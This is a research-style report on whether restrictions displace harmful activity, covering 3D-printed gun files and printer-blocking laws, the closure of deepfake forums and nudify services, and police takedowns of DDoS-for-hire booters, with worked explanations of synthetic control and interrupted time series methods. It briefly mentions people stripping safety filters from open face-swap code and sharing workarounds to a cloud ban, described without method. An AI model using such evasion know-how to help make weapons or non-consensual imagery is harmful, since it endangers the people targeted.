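Cheaper printers are a more likely explanation. Decker estimates that the number in use has grown from 30,000 to more than three million since 2012, and some now cost only a few hundred dollars. The designs have also improved. UNIDIR notes a strong shift towards designs that need no regulated components, which removes one way for a strict law to limit them.

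That shift is partly a response to gun laws. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported that the designer of one widely used gun avoided regulated parts to get around strict laws. So restrictions on guns seem to have influenced what designers made, even if restrictions on files had little effect on who could download them. This displacement in method is slow, and an evaluation lasting a year or two would miss it.

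The restrictions on kits may have added to the demand for printing. An Everytown official quoted in *Gun safety advocates warn of a surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons* (Associated Press, October 2025, carried by AM 920 The Answer) compared the rise of printed guns to the early years of the kits. The timing in New York is also consistent with this. But printing would have grown somewhat anyway as printers became cheaper, and nobody knows by how much.

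Part of the rise must also come from police paying more attention. Everytown says that 28 cities now collect data on printed guns, and officers who can recognize printed plastic will record guns as "3D-printed" that would once have been recorded as "homemade". Some guns that police logged as ghost guns in 2020 were probably printed.

A comparison between American states could separate these explanations, because printers got cheaper everywhere while only some states restricted kits. Suppose that after a state bans kits, the number of kit guns police find each year falls from 1,000 to 400, while the number of printed guns rises from 10 to 100. In a similar state without a ban, kit guns stay at 1,000 and printed guns rise from 10 to 60. Cheaper printers would account for the increase of 50 printed guns seen in both states. The other 40 in the state with the ban would be displacement, equal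 to about 7% of the 600-gun drop in kit guns.

Researchers could remove the effect of police attention by counting only guns recovered after shootings. Police collect those regardless of their interest in 3D printing, whereas the number they find in workshops depends on how many workshops they search. Examiners could also go back to stored guns from 2020 and record how each was made. Both methods would need police forces to agree on what counts as a printed gun, since many have a printed frame and factory-made metal parts.

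The same comparison would not work for file restrictions, because a file posted in one state is available in all of them. A California law against distributing files should not change the gap between California and its neighbours, even if it reduced the supply for everyone. The best test, which nobody seems to have tried, would be to count new prints in hobbyist forums, or guns recovered a year or two later, after a big general website suddenly removed its files.

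### Countries with strict and loose gun laws

Arrest counts can't be compared fairly between countries because they depend on what each country forbids. In October 2026 New Zealand police charged a man with, among other things, possessing a digital blueprint with intent to make a gun illegally. In most American states a person who may lawfully own guns could print the same gun for personal use without being counted in arrest figures.

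In New Zealand, the size of a seizure depends heavily on whether whole guns or parts are counted. New Zealand Police's *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms* (2026) announced the seizure of more than 300 "firearms, parts, and ammunition" at a house in Kaiapoi on 20 October. Police found five fully working printed guns, two cut-down guns, 33 rounds of ammunition and about 360 printed parts. News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026) reports that an operation with Australian agencies in the same week led to 39 arrests in New Zealand and the seizure of 67 illegal guns, 88 gun parts and 1,489 printed parts. If that total includes the Kaiapoi seizure, one house accounts for nearly a quarter of the printed parts.

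Interest in printing guns is probably higher where gun laws are strict. A New Zealand gang that cannot easily buy a factory-made pistol gains a lot from printing one. An American who would fail a background check can often more easily get a stolen gun or one from a state with weaker laws. In 2023, 46% of the California crime guns that federal agents traced to a dealer came from dealers in other states.

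Australia is the usual example of a strict country with a printing problem, and SBS called it a global hotspot. But recorded arrests there never exceeded five a year between 2015 and 2022, which suggests the label is based on seizures or impressions. Printed guns in strict countries include serious weapons. The National Crime Agency's *Armourer who built 3D printed sub-machine gun jailed* reports a British sentence of 13 years and eight months. Without counts that use the same definitions in each country, it is impossible to say how much of the interest in printing comes from strict laws. UNIDIR still places printed weapons at the margins of the illegal arms trade.

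The trade is also only partly hidden. UNIDIR says that people still sell and promote printed weapons through postal services, online shops and social media, which are run by ordinary companies that police can approach.

### Printers that refuse to make guns

Since files proved hard to restrict, some American states have turned to the printers instead. In 2025 Manhattan's district attorney asked a Chinese printer maker to install software that would block common gun parts. In May 2026 New York became the first state to pass a law on such software. A panel of experts will set standards for programs that compare each design with a library of gun parts and reject close matches. Printer makers would not have to include them until 2029, or later if the panel finds that this isn't feasible.

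California's Governor Newsom signed a similar bill on 26 September 2026, but it might never take effect. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), an early draft would have banned the sale of printers without blocking software, starting on a fixed date in 2029, and made it a crime to disable the software in order to make guns. The final law depends on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards. Starting no later than July 2027, the state must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking software, but it no longer has to check if there is none by July 2029.

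The draft's criminal penalty alarmed people who modify their own machines. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* reported the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the penalty would in effect have criminalised open-source software from other suppliers. Legislators dropped the penalty, which protects people who lawfully modify their printers but also means that a gun maker who switches the software off would not face it.

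Stevenson, who runs a 3D-printing news site, argues in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (2026) that reliable detection is impossible because gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless ones. He concludes that ASTM will never issue a standard and that the law is effectively dead. Decker's association supports both states' laws, but he told Lieb that they would not work, because criminals would alter their designs or print elsewhere. An employee of Physna, which sells shape-matching software, said the technology was ready. He has a commercial interest in saying so, just as the printing industry has a commercial interest in denying it.

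Stevenson is right that no filter will catch every gun part, but software that recognised only unaltered copies of the best-known designs could still stop a curious teenager who downloads a file and presses print, though not someone who knows how to change the design or the printer's software. The law's usefulness depends on how many dangerous users are casual, which the seizure and arrest data don't measure.

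Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that printers might block harmless pipes that look like gun parts, and that checking designs on a remote server would expose people's private or commercial work. These problems would affect nearly everyone who owns a new printer, though only a tiny share would ever try to print a gun.

Another weakness of the law is that it exempts existing printers, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*. More than three million printers are already in use worldwide, and their owners can keep printing whatever they choose until the machines wear out.

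## Before-and-after comparisons: bans on deepfake tools and forums

Deepfake activity is easier to measure than gun printing because people who make deepfakes usually want to show them to someone, while a printed gun can stay hidden. The forums where people share deepfakes date every post, so researchers can count activity week by week before and after a restriction.

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording in which AI software has changed a real person's face, body or voice. Film studios use the technique for special effects, but most deepfakes online are sexual, and the people in them did not agree to it. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 98% are sexual. Governments and companies have tried closing deepfake forums and restricting the software.

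### From Reddit to a site of its own

Deepfakes first drew wide attention in December 2017 through a Reddit forum. Members posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in, though about half the threads were about getting the software to work. Reddit closed the forum in February 2018, and Twitter, Discord and other platforms removed similar groups. Face-swap code was already public by then, and developers kept improving it publicly.

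Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, counted public posts on the Reddit forum and on its main successor, MrDeepFakes, which opened eight days after the ban. The Reddit forum had about 7,600 posts in its busiest month, January 2018. MrDeepFakes averaged 724.5 posts a month from January 2020 to August 2021, or 9.5% of that peak.

Taken at face value, this is a displacement share of about a tenth, similar to the share of The Pirate Bay's lost visits that reappeared at other torrent sites. But the peak came during a burst of press coverage, and some of the interest would have faded without a ban. The count also excludes Discord groups, a large Russian group on Telegram and a Reddit forum for non-sexual deepfakes. However, the software improved a lot in those years, so the original forum might have kept growing if Reddit hadn't banned it.

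The ban does not seem to have separated casual users from committed ones. On the Reddit forum, 95% of posters had written ten posts or fewer, compared with 93% on its successor, MrDeepFakes. Most of the Reddit forum's users did not move to MrDeepFakes, which then attracted casual users of its own.

It also became more commercial. The Reddit forum had about seven requests a month from people offering to pay for a deepfake, while MrDeepFakes had 70 in August 2021. On MrDeepFakes, 98.5% of all request threads were for pornography. Sellers usually replied by inviting the buyer to a private conversation, so outsiders could not see how many deals followed or at what price. This gives some support to the claim that what remains after a restriction is harder to see and more harmful.

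Timmerman and colleagues argue that the blanket ban also pushed people with lawful interests towards MrDeepFakes, a pornography site. They watched 30 deepfake tutorials on YouTube and found that 17 linked to one of two popular programs, whose download pages sent users to MrDeepFakes for help. One user there, who described himself as an experienced visual-effects artist, was looking for projects. However, the non-sexual Reddit forum was open to such people throughout, and the researchers could not explain why so many technical discussions took place on MrDeepFakes.

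MrDeepFakes had little activity in its first few years and grew quickly from 2021, when Google searches for deepfakes also rose. By November 2023 it held 42,986 videos from 1,880 uploaders, with more than 1.5 billion total views, according to Han and colleagues. Sellers asked $87.50 on average for a custom video. Forum members answered 81% of technical questions, half of them within three and a half hours. The site was public, and by mid-2024 it was one of the 10,000 most popular in the world. The Reddit ban moved the activity without driving it underground, and the rapid growth came three years after the ban, when interest in deepfakes was rising everywhere.

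### The closure of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, MrDeepFakes announced on its home page that "a critical service provider has terminated service permanently", that it had lost data and that it would not relaunch (NHPR, *Major deepfake porn site shuts down*, 2025).

A week earlier, on 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. President Trump signed it on 19 May. The timing suggests that the service provider withdrew because of the vote, but nobody has confirmed this.

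After MrDeepFakes closed, its members could have given up, gone to other public sites, or moved into private groups where researchers can't count them. To find out what the closure did, researchers would have to estimate how busy other sites would have been if the House had not voted and MrDeepFakes had stayed open.

### How a synthetic control works

Posting on adult sites varies with the season, outages and each site's popularity, so simply comparing April with June would be weak evidence of an event's effect. Synthetic control is designed to address this. It estimates what would have happened in one place without the event by combining data from several places that the event did not affect.

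Suppose a forum has a section for fakes and two other sections, X and Y. In the three weeks before a law passes, the fakes section has 100, 110 and 120 posts. X has 80, 100 and 120, and Y has 120 every week. The average of X and Y matches the fakes section exactly in all three weeks, though neither matches it well alone. In the week after the law passes, X has 140 posts and Y has 120, so the method predicts 130 for the fakes section. If that section has 160, the estimated effect of the law is 30 extra posts.

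In general, the estimated effect in a given week is

Y − (w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ)

where Y is activity in the affected section, X₁ to Xₙ are activity in the comparison sections, and w₁ to wₙ are weights. No weight can be negative and together they add up to one. A computer chooses the weights that best reproduce Y in the weeks before the event. The estimate is only as good as three assumptions: the blend fitted well beforehand, the event left the comparison sections alone, and nothing else hit the affected section at the same time.

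A gap can also arise by chance. To check, the researcher pretends that the event happened to each comparison section in turn and builds a blend for each. The researcher then divides the average squared gap between the section and its blend after the event by the average squared gap before it. If the gap is 10 posts in every week before the event and 60 in every week after, the ratio is 36.

The researcher then ranks all the ratios. If the truly affected section ranks first out of 27, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037, because that section would rank first about one time in 27 even if the event had no effect. The p-value cannot go lower than that, however large the gap, so a test with few comparison sections cannot give strong evidence.

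### Posting on three other sites

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, applied this method to three sites that were still open. They collected 48 weeks of posts, from November 2024 to September 2025, and treated the House vote and the closure as a single event dated 28 April. For comparison, they used other adult sections of each site, such as those for particular genres or pictures from subscription services.

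The study leaves two of the sites unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a forum with 2.7 million registered users and a section for fakes of well-known adults. Website B is a picture-sharing site where users label their own posts, and the study covered those labelled "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". The third site is 4chan, an anonymous message board with little moderation, where the study covered the board for adult requests. In a sample of 1,000 posts that opened a thread there, 86% were requests for sexual fakes, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate rather than anyone famous.

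| Site and section | Average weekly gap from the counterfactual | Rank of its ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes: posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
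| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests: posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

Newly active contributors are people who had posted nothing in the previous two months. 4chan's users are anonymous, so it has no such figure.

The gains were large for Website A and 4chan. Website A's fakes section gained 737 posts a week, about half its average of roughly 1,500 over the whole period. The gain on 4chan's request board was about a third of its average, and the gain in Website B's AI posts was about a ninth of theirs.

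Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity to other sites without reducing it. Their results are good evidence that posting on these three sites did not collapse when Congress acted, but much weaker evidence that the closure caused the rise or that the people behind it came from MrDeepFakes.

### Movement or growth

Posting on Website A began to rise above the counterfactual in mid-March, and the gap was plain by mid-April, before the House voted and weeks before MrDeepFakes went offline in May. The sudden closure therefore cannot have caused the start of the increase.

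Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law. Britain's Online Safety Act had also set a deadline of 16 March for websites to assess the risk of illegal content. When they moved the event to that date in their analysis, the average gain stayed about the same, at 763 posts and 103 contributors a week, but the ratio for posts rose from 79 to 635. The blend fitted far better when the weeks after mid-March no longer counted as "before", as one would expect if something changed then. The cause could have been the British deadline, the American bill, a new AI tool or a change in how Website A was run. Users who feared the law had a reason to choose that site, because its operators appear to ignore removal requests and its registration records point to Belize, but nobody tracked individual users from one site to another.

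4chan's figures have a different problem. An incident took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, and it came back three days before the House vote. Its boards were still returning to their usual level around 19 May, so part of the gap may reflect how fast each board recovered. The p-value of 0.100 was the lowest possible with only nine comparison boards, and the study marks the result as significant for that reason. But a board would rank first by luck one time in ten, so the result is not strong evidence. Yet 4chan accounts for about four-fifths of the combined gain of 4,134 posts a week on the three sites.

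MrDeepFakes specialised in fakes of celebrities, so any members who moved to Website B should have posted under "Fakes" or "Celebrities". Posts labelled "Fakes" grew no faster than expected, and posts labelled "Celebrities" fell, though not significantly. The rise came under "AI-generated", a label that can also cover invented people. It did not begin until mid-June, after a small dip, and was then steep until mid-July. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that users may have changed labels to avoid attention, which would partly explain both the rise and the fall.

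A more serious problem at all three sites is that the method would count a rise in posting caused by better AI tools as an effect of the law. These tools improved and became easier to use throughout 2025, which would have raised posting in the sections the study treated as affected but not in the comparison sections, which contain ordinary pornography.

The Act covers real intimate images as well as fakes, so it may also have discouraged people from posting leaked pictures in the comparison sections of the same sites. That would have lowered the counterfactual and made the gain in fakes look bigger than it was. A better comparison would be between AI images of real people and AI images of invented adults. Better software helps people make both, but the Act restricts only the first.

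MrDeepFakes also seems to have been too small to account for the rise. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count 48,734 posts on the site, an average of about 160 a week. They describe this as seven years of activity, but their data end in November 2023, less than six years after the site opened. Adding the 42,986 videos to the 43,350 forum posts that Han and colleagues collected gives a higher average, about 290 a week. If the site was three times as active as that in 2025, and every contribution moved to one of the three sites, this would explain about 870 of the 4,134 extra posts, or a fifth.

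On those generous assumptions, movement could explain the whole gain of 840 posts a week on Websites A and B. The number of new contributors makes this unlikely. Over the 23 weeks after the vote, Website A gained about 2,560 more newly active contributors than its counterfactual, but only 1,880 people had uploaded a video to MrDeepFakes by late 2023. Some contributors were probably counted twice because they stopped for two months and came back, and others may have posted only in the MrDeepFakes forum. Still, many of the newcomers must have come from somewhere else, and growth is the most likely explanation.

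Without weekly counts from MrDeepFakes just before it closed, nobody can calculate a displacement quotient for its closure. Researchers could learn more by checking whether usernames from the old site appear on Website A, but this would come close to identifying individuals, which both research teams deliberately avoided.

The study also does not account for audience size. MrDeepFakes had more than a billion views, and people could land on it by accident when searching for a celebrity's name. Website A shows its fakes section only to people with an account. Fewer people may therefore have watched sexual deepfakes even as the number of posts rose. For the women in the videos, the size of the audience is a large part of the harm.

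Finally, the study ended well before the Act took full effect. Criminal penalties applied from May 2025, but platforms did not have to remove images on request until 19 May 2026. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign of removals on any of the three sites. They tested the combined effect of a law's announcement and the loss of one forum, so enforcement may still work better than announcement. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) records a 4chan exchange from October 2025 in which one user asked whether the American law had led to any arrests for posts, and another answered that it had not and that people were posting celebrity deepfakes every day.

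There is some evidence that a law people expect to be enforced would deter even committed users. In February 2024, a MrDeepFakes moderator who also made deepfakes told other members that a ban would let him stop without feeling bad about it and do creative work he could be proud of. One man's remark is weak evidence, but he is the kind of expert user whom bans supposedly don't deter.

### Restrictions on the software

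The oldest restrictions on deepfake tools are on code. In June 2019 the maker of an early app for "undressing" photographs of women withdrew it within days of a public outcry. In August 2024 GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, disabled the page of the face-swap program that members of the MrDeepFakes forum liked best, for breaking its terms of service. By then the program had been public for years. Han and colleagues found that the forum linked to 141 code pages on GitHub, 13 of which were copies of the program. Nobody seems to have measured whether fewer people used it after GitHub disabled the page.

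Safety features inside open code have done no better. One program that can swap a face in a single step came with a filter against sexual images, but seven of the nine modified copies that forum members linked to bypassed it. The developers could refuse to help people who made pornography, but forum members helped them instead.

Services are easier to restrict than freely available software. Training a face-swap model takes a powerful graphics card, and many members who could not afford one used a free cloud service from Google. In May 2022 Google banned training deepfakes on the service. Within a month members were complaining that their sessions kept cutting out, and others were sharing ways around the ban. Two years later, reports conflicted on whether the workarounds still worked. Han and colleagues judged, based only on anecdotes, that such rules make deepfakes expensive or difficult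 enough to deter people with less money or skill. Many users of large open-weight AI models also depend on cloud companies.

Many deepfake makers have moved from face-swap programs to open-weight image generators. To make pictures of a particular person, a user adds a small file trained on photographs of that person. People trade these files on model-sharing sites. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied the largest such site in America, which had 12 to 13 million visitors a month in late 2024. The site let users offer rewards for content they wanted, and the team collected all 4,847 public offers from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 323 asked for deepfakes of real people, including some explicit ones, which the site's rules already prohibited.

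The same site announced policy changes in April 2025. In May it removed all models made to depict real people, and later that month it stopped taking card payments. Medeiros and colleagues looked for the effect in 282,154 posts from a long-running 4chan thread about making sexual fakes, which they collected from 9 June to 21 November 2025. Mentions of models, guides and file-sharing services rose in July and August and then fell back. They interpret this as possible displacement from the model-sharing site to 4chan.

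The evidence for this is thin because the data start after the removal, so there is no April count for comparison. June covers only 22 days, which may make July look busier than it was. Users' posts are more informative. One user complained in July that since the ban people had to make new files privately, and that he could not find the ones he wanted. The guides that members shared still led to 156 such files, depicting 141 famous women, so a newcomer could get a file for a popular target. By the time Medeiros and colleagues wrote up their study, many of the guides had gone offline too.

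The removal seems to have left users with somewhat more work and less choice. It did not stop people who were willing to train a file themselves, and one member of the thread claimed to have made one for every girl he knew. But most people in the thread could not or did not want to do this. They posted 17,702 requests for someone else to make an image, and only 62 of those requests received one in a public reply, though others may have received one in private.

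People who make their own fakes often learn how from others. Medeiros and colleagues tracked 391 users who posted under a name, 71 of whom began posting their own fakes during the study. Forty of those 71 had earlier exchanged messages with a member who taught others. The American law punishes people who publish the images and puts duties on the sites that host them, but it does not cover people who teach how to make them.

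Some of this activity has moved underground in the strict sense. Some long-standing members said they used an encrypted messaging app for the most extreme material, and one said the law did not technically cover sharing there. Only 547 posts in the thread, about one in 500, mention the app. That count is a poor measure of how much sharing happens in the app, because the public thread can show only the invitations.

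### Websites that need no skill

Most people who want a sexual fake of someone they know use a "nudify" site or app, which turns an ordinary photograph into a nude one, rather than training a model. These services charge fees, advertise and offer customer support, so they should be much easier to restrict than downloadable files.

Nudify sites were nevertheless doing well in 2025. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reported that ten of the top sites together had more than ten million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of the best known had nearly two million, over twice its monthly average for the previous winter and spring. A list of leading sites makes the trade look healthier than it is, because sites that close drop off the list, but the total shows no sign that the new American law deterred customers. The law forbids publishing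 such pictures, so a customer who keeps them private does not break it.

The companies these sites relied on had not cut them off either. Indicator counted more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools on Meta's platforms during the year. Five of the ten sites used Cloudflare, an internet services company, and six let customers sign in with a Google account. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found the tools through simple searches on Google and Bing, according to 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*. The trade was not underground, since it advertised on Facebook, and its survival does not show what would happen if those companies refused its business.

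Customers do much of the marketing for nudify apps. In six Reddit forums, Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned one of 54 such apps, and two-thirds contained a referral link that earns the poster free credits. In October 2025 the provider of the most popular app gave itself the right to cancel those rewards. Mentions of the app dropped sharply, and many of those that remained were complaints about lost credits. The researchers take this as proof that a provider can curb promotion. However, mentions measure advertising rather than use, and some users moved to other apps.

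Closed sites are also easy to replace. Researchers who studied 20 nudify sites in August 2024 reported in an article for USENIX, an association for computing researchers, that some sites pay promoters commissions of up to 50%. Some also rent out their image-making system, so anyone can build a new site on it. Shutting down a shared system would affect many sites at once, much as shutting Megaupload removed the stored films and not just a list of links, whereas closing a single site that rents the system removes only a name and a web address.

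In June 2026, American authorities used the TAKE IT DOWN Act to seize two web addresses that hosted sexual deepfakes of famous women, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). Nobody has yet published figures on where the sites' visitors went.

The European Union has gone further and banned the tools. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Because it applies to one group of countries from a known date, it could provide the clean test that the American law does not. Researchers could compare visits from inside the EU with visits from similar countries outside it. They would have to allow for virtual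 private networks, which would make the ban look more effective than it is.

### What happened to other banned communities

Research on other online communities gives mixed results, partly because studies measured different things. Some covered only the platform that imposed the ban. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) examined Reddit's 2015 ban on several hateful forums. Many members stopped using their accounts, and those who stayed on Reddit cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The ban worked for Reddit, but data from Reddit cannot show what the people who left did next.

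*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) traced two banned Reddit forums, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, to the websites that members set up as replacements. Posts, active users and newcomers all fell in both cases, but the Trump supporters who moved showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before. *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (Ali, Saeed and colleagues, 2021) similarly found that people who joined a more permissive network after Twitter or Reddit suspended them posted more, and more aggressively, but to a smaller potential audience.

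Reddit's deepfake ban fits this pattern well. Public activity fell by about 90%, and what was left was more commercial and more uniformly pornographic. The closure of MrDeepFakes does not fit, probably because its users had more alternatives. When Reddit imposed its ban in February 2018, there was no other deepfake forum of any size, so members had to build one and find each other again. When MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, Websites A and B were already larger than it was, so users could move in an afternoon, as in the version of the Keyring case where an open site abroad takes over.

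The American market for online sex advertisements looks similar. In 2018, two large advertising sites shut down two weeks after Congress passed laws against sites that assist sex trafficking. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Danaher and Smith, 2022) found that within months, advertisements and visitors had risen significantly on sites beyond American jurisdiction. The shutdowns had no apparent effect on arrests for prostitution or on violence against women.

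The persistence of the people behind a restriction also matters. In late 2022, several technology companies withdrew their services from a long-running forum whose members harassed people. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2024), in *No Easy Way Out*, showed that the forum was intermittently offline for several weeks while part of its activity moved to Telegram and to older web addresses. Then the campaigners lost interest, the forum returned to its main address and its users quickly came back.

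## Attack measurements after police takedowns: hacking services and malware

Forum posts show how active deepfake makers are, but not how many people they hurt. Researchers can count attacks directly for booters, which are websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks by subscription. A DDoS attack sends so much traffic to a website or home internet connection that it stops working. Several studies have counted these attacks worldwide before and after police closed booter sites.

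Most booter customers want to boot an opponent out of an online game, which is where the name comes from, and some are pupils trying to disrupt an online exam. Operators prefer the name "stresser" and say they sell stress testing. Checking how much traffic a server can take is ordinary, lawful work if its owner agrees, but most booter attacks hit people who never agreed to a test. Running a booter and buying an attack from one are both illegal in most countries. Closing booters therefore does very little harm to lawful users, unlike most restrictions on dual-use software.

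### Decoy servers that count attacks

Many booters bounce their traffic off other people's misconfigured servers, which multiplies the traffic and hides its origin. Researchers run decoys that look like such servers but pass nothing on. When a booter tries to use a decoy, the decoy records the victim's address and the time.

The decoys record an attack no matter which booter sold it, so if police close one site and its customers buy just as many attacks from another, the count stays the same. The burglary and piracy studies had no measure like this.

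However, the decoys miss some changes in attack method. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared the decoys' records with a partial attack log from Webstresser, a large booter. The decoys had recorded 97% of the attacks that used three particular methods, but only a third of all the attacks that were probably bounced off other servers. They also miss attacks sent directly from infected computers, so if a booter switches to these, its attacks can disappear from the count even though they continue.

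Booters' counters provide a second measure. About three-quarters of booters display a running total of attacks to impress customers, and researchers record the totals weekly. Collier and colleagues tested whether the operators had made up these numbers. They excluded one booter that kept reporting multiples of 1,000, but the largest booters' figures varied as real counts do. The totals also fell sharply at the same times as the decoys' counts.

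### How an interrupted time series works

The synthetic control method used on deepfake forums requires places that the event did not affect, and there may be none after a worldwide police operation. An interrupted time series analysis instead predicts activity from its own past levels.

Suppose decoys record 1,000 attacks a week in late September, the number has been growing by 10 a week, and December attacks are usually 10% above the trend. Twelve weeks later, the police close several booters. The trend predicts 1,120 attacks a week, and the December adjustment raises this to 1,232. If the decoys record 924, attacks are 25% below the prediction. Comparing December directly with September would show a fall of 8%.

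The studies of booters use a model of roughly this form:

ln(expected attacks in week t) = a + b·t + s + c·D

Here a is the starting level, b is the growth trend, and s is the adjustment for the month. D is 1 in the weeks when the police action may have had an effect and 0 otherwise. The percentage effect is eᶜ − 1, so c = −0.393 means 32% fewer attacks than expected.

The researchers choose how many weeks D stays at 1, usually by trying several periods and keeping the one that fits best. This tends to make an effect look larger and more certain than if they had fixed the period in advance. As with synthetic control, the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that happened in those weeks.

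### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

The largest campaign against booters began on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of the booters operating at the time. Police arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. On 5 May 2023 the FBI seized 13 more addresses belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had also lost addresses in December.

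Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) published the fullest study of the campaign, *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of them had helped the police monitor and rank the booters beforehand, and they hosted the police notice that replaced each seized site, so they could log everyone who tried to visit.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
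| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new address to a working site | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Seized addresses registered in the United States | 88% | 69% |

Most of the revived sites kept their old name and changed only the ending of the address. Operators announced the new addresses on the messaging app Telegram and extended customers' subscriptions to make up for the lost time. None of the operators taken down in May gave up, probably because the less committed ones had already left after December. The operators taken down in May also seem to have been better prepared, and fewer relied on American companies for their addresses, though 11 booters are too few to be sure of either change.

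Reopening a site did not bring back most of its visitors. The 49 addresses had about 20,000–25,000 visits a day in total before the seizures, and their replacements had about 5,000 two weeks afterwards. Vu and colleagues put the reduction at 80–90%, though their daily figures suggest 75–80%. The May seizures cut visits to the replacement sites by 70%, but visits recovered within two weeks, which suggests that the remaining customers were more determined. The sites that replaced those seized in May attracted very few visitors.

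Most visitors to the police notice appear from its logs to have been casual users. About 2% of visits came through VPNs or similar public proxies, and none came through Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. By contrast, more than 60% of transactions at one cryptocurrency mixing service came through anonymous connections. Three-quarters of the internet addresses appeared in the logs for only one seized site, and fewer than 1% appeared for more than ten. However, some visitors were probably just curious about the news, and the researchers could recognise only proxies on a commercial list.

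### How far attacks fell

Vu and colleagues checked four sets of attack records. Two came from separate networks of decoys, one from the booters' counters and one from Netscout, which helps networks defend against attacks. The modelled effects in the table are the paper's published coefficients converted into percentages. Only the December effects marked with an asterisk are statistically significant.

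| Source | Weekly attacks before and after December 2022 | Modelled effect, December 2022 | Modelled effect, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39%* | +27% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43%* | −33% |
| Netscout, attacks of the type booters mostly use | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16%* | +3% |
| Netscout, other attacks | 300,000 to 240,000 | −1% | +3% |
| Booters' own counters | 55 million to 45 million | −13%* | 0% |

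Vu and colleagues report that attacks fell by 20–40% after the December takedowns, but returned to their earlier level or above it within about six weeks at most. They found no clear effect in May. The counters' totals are more than a hundred times Netscout's, so the counters are more useful for showing whether attacks rose or fell than for showing how many there were.

The December effect could be smaller than the summary suggests. The model's margin of error for the Cambridge decoys ranges from a 3% fall to a 62% fall. At Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, the same model shows a fall of 37% at the Cambridge decoys and 18% in Netscout's records of the booters' main type of attack. The Netscout fall was slightly larger than the fall Netscout recorded after the seizures. The other two sources show no significant fall that Christmas. The two years of data include only two Decembers,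 too few to show what a normal December looks like. Vu and colleagues accept that their estimate is an upper bound that may include a seasonal decline.

The timing of the fall is better evidence that the seizures had some effect. Kristoff's *Global DDoS-for-hire Takedown*, an analysis for Netscout, found that one common type of attack was on average 40% less frequent after the seizures than before. These attacks dropped suddenly in mid-December 2022, whereas they had declined gradually the previous year. Kristoff, who also worked on the larger study, still called a worldwide decrease only "probable".

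Even a temporary fall in attacks spares some victims. A 20–40% reduction for six weeks prevents about 2–5% of the attacks booters normally launch in a year. Someone who looked only at how quickly the sites reopened would miss this benefit. Seizing more sites every six weeks might sustain the reduction, but the May result suggests that repeated seizures of the same kind work less well.

The seized sites never regained most of their visitors, but the number of attacks recovered, so customers or newcomers must have found other suppliers. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks shown on booters' counters, survived both waves but grew no faster than before. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery to many new small booters. By February 2023, the displacement share was therefore close to 100%, unless new demand had replaced customers who gave up. Most of these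 suppliers advertised publicly on Telegram, so the trade had moved but had not gone far underground.

### Two studies of the 2018 takedown

In an earlier operation on 19 December 2018, the FBI seized 15 addresses and announced the arrest of three operators. Two teams studied its effects: Collier and colleagues, and Kopp, Santanna and colleagues in *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019). They presented their results at the same conference and disagreed on whether victims had benefited.

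| | Collier and colleagues | Kopp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Decoys worldwide, June 2016 to April 2019 | Traffic through one internet exchange and two internet providers, September 2018 to January 2019 |
| Comparison | A prediction from trend and season | The 30 or 40 days before and after |
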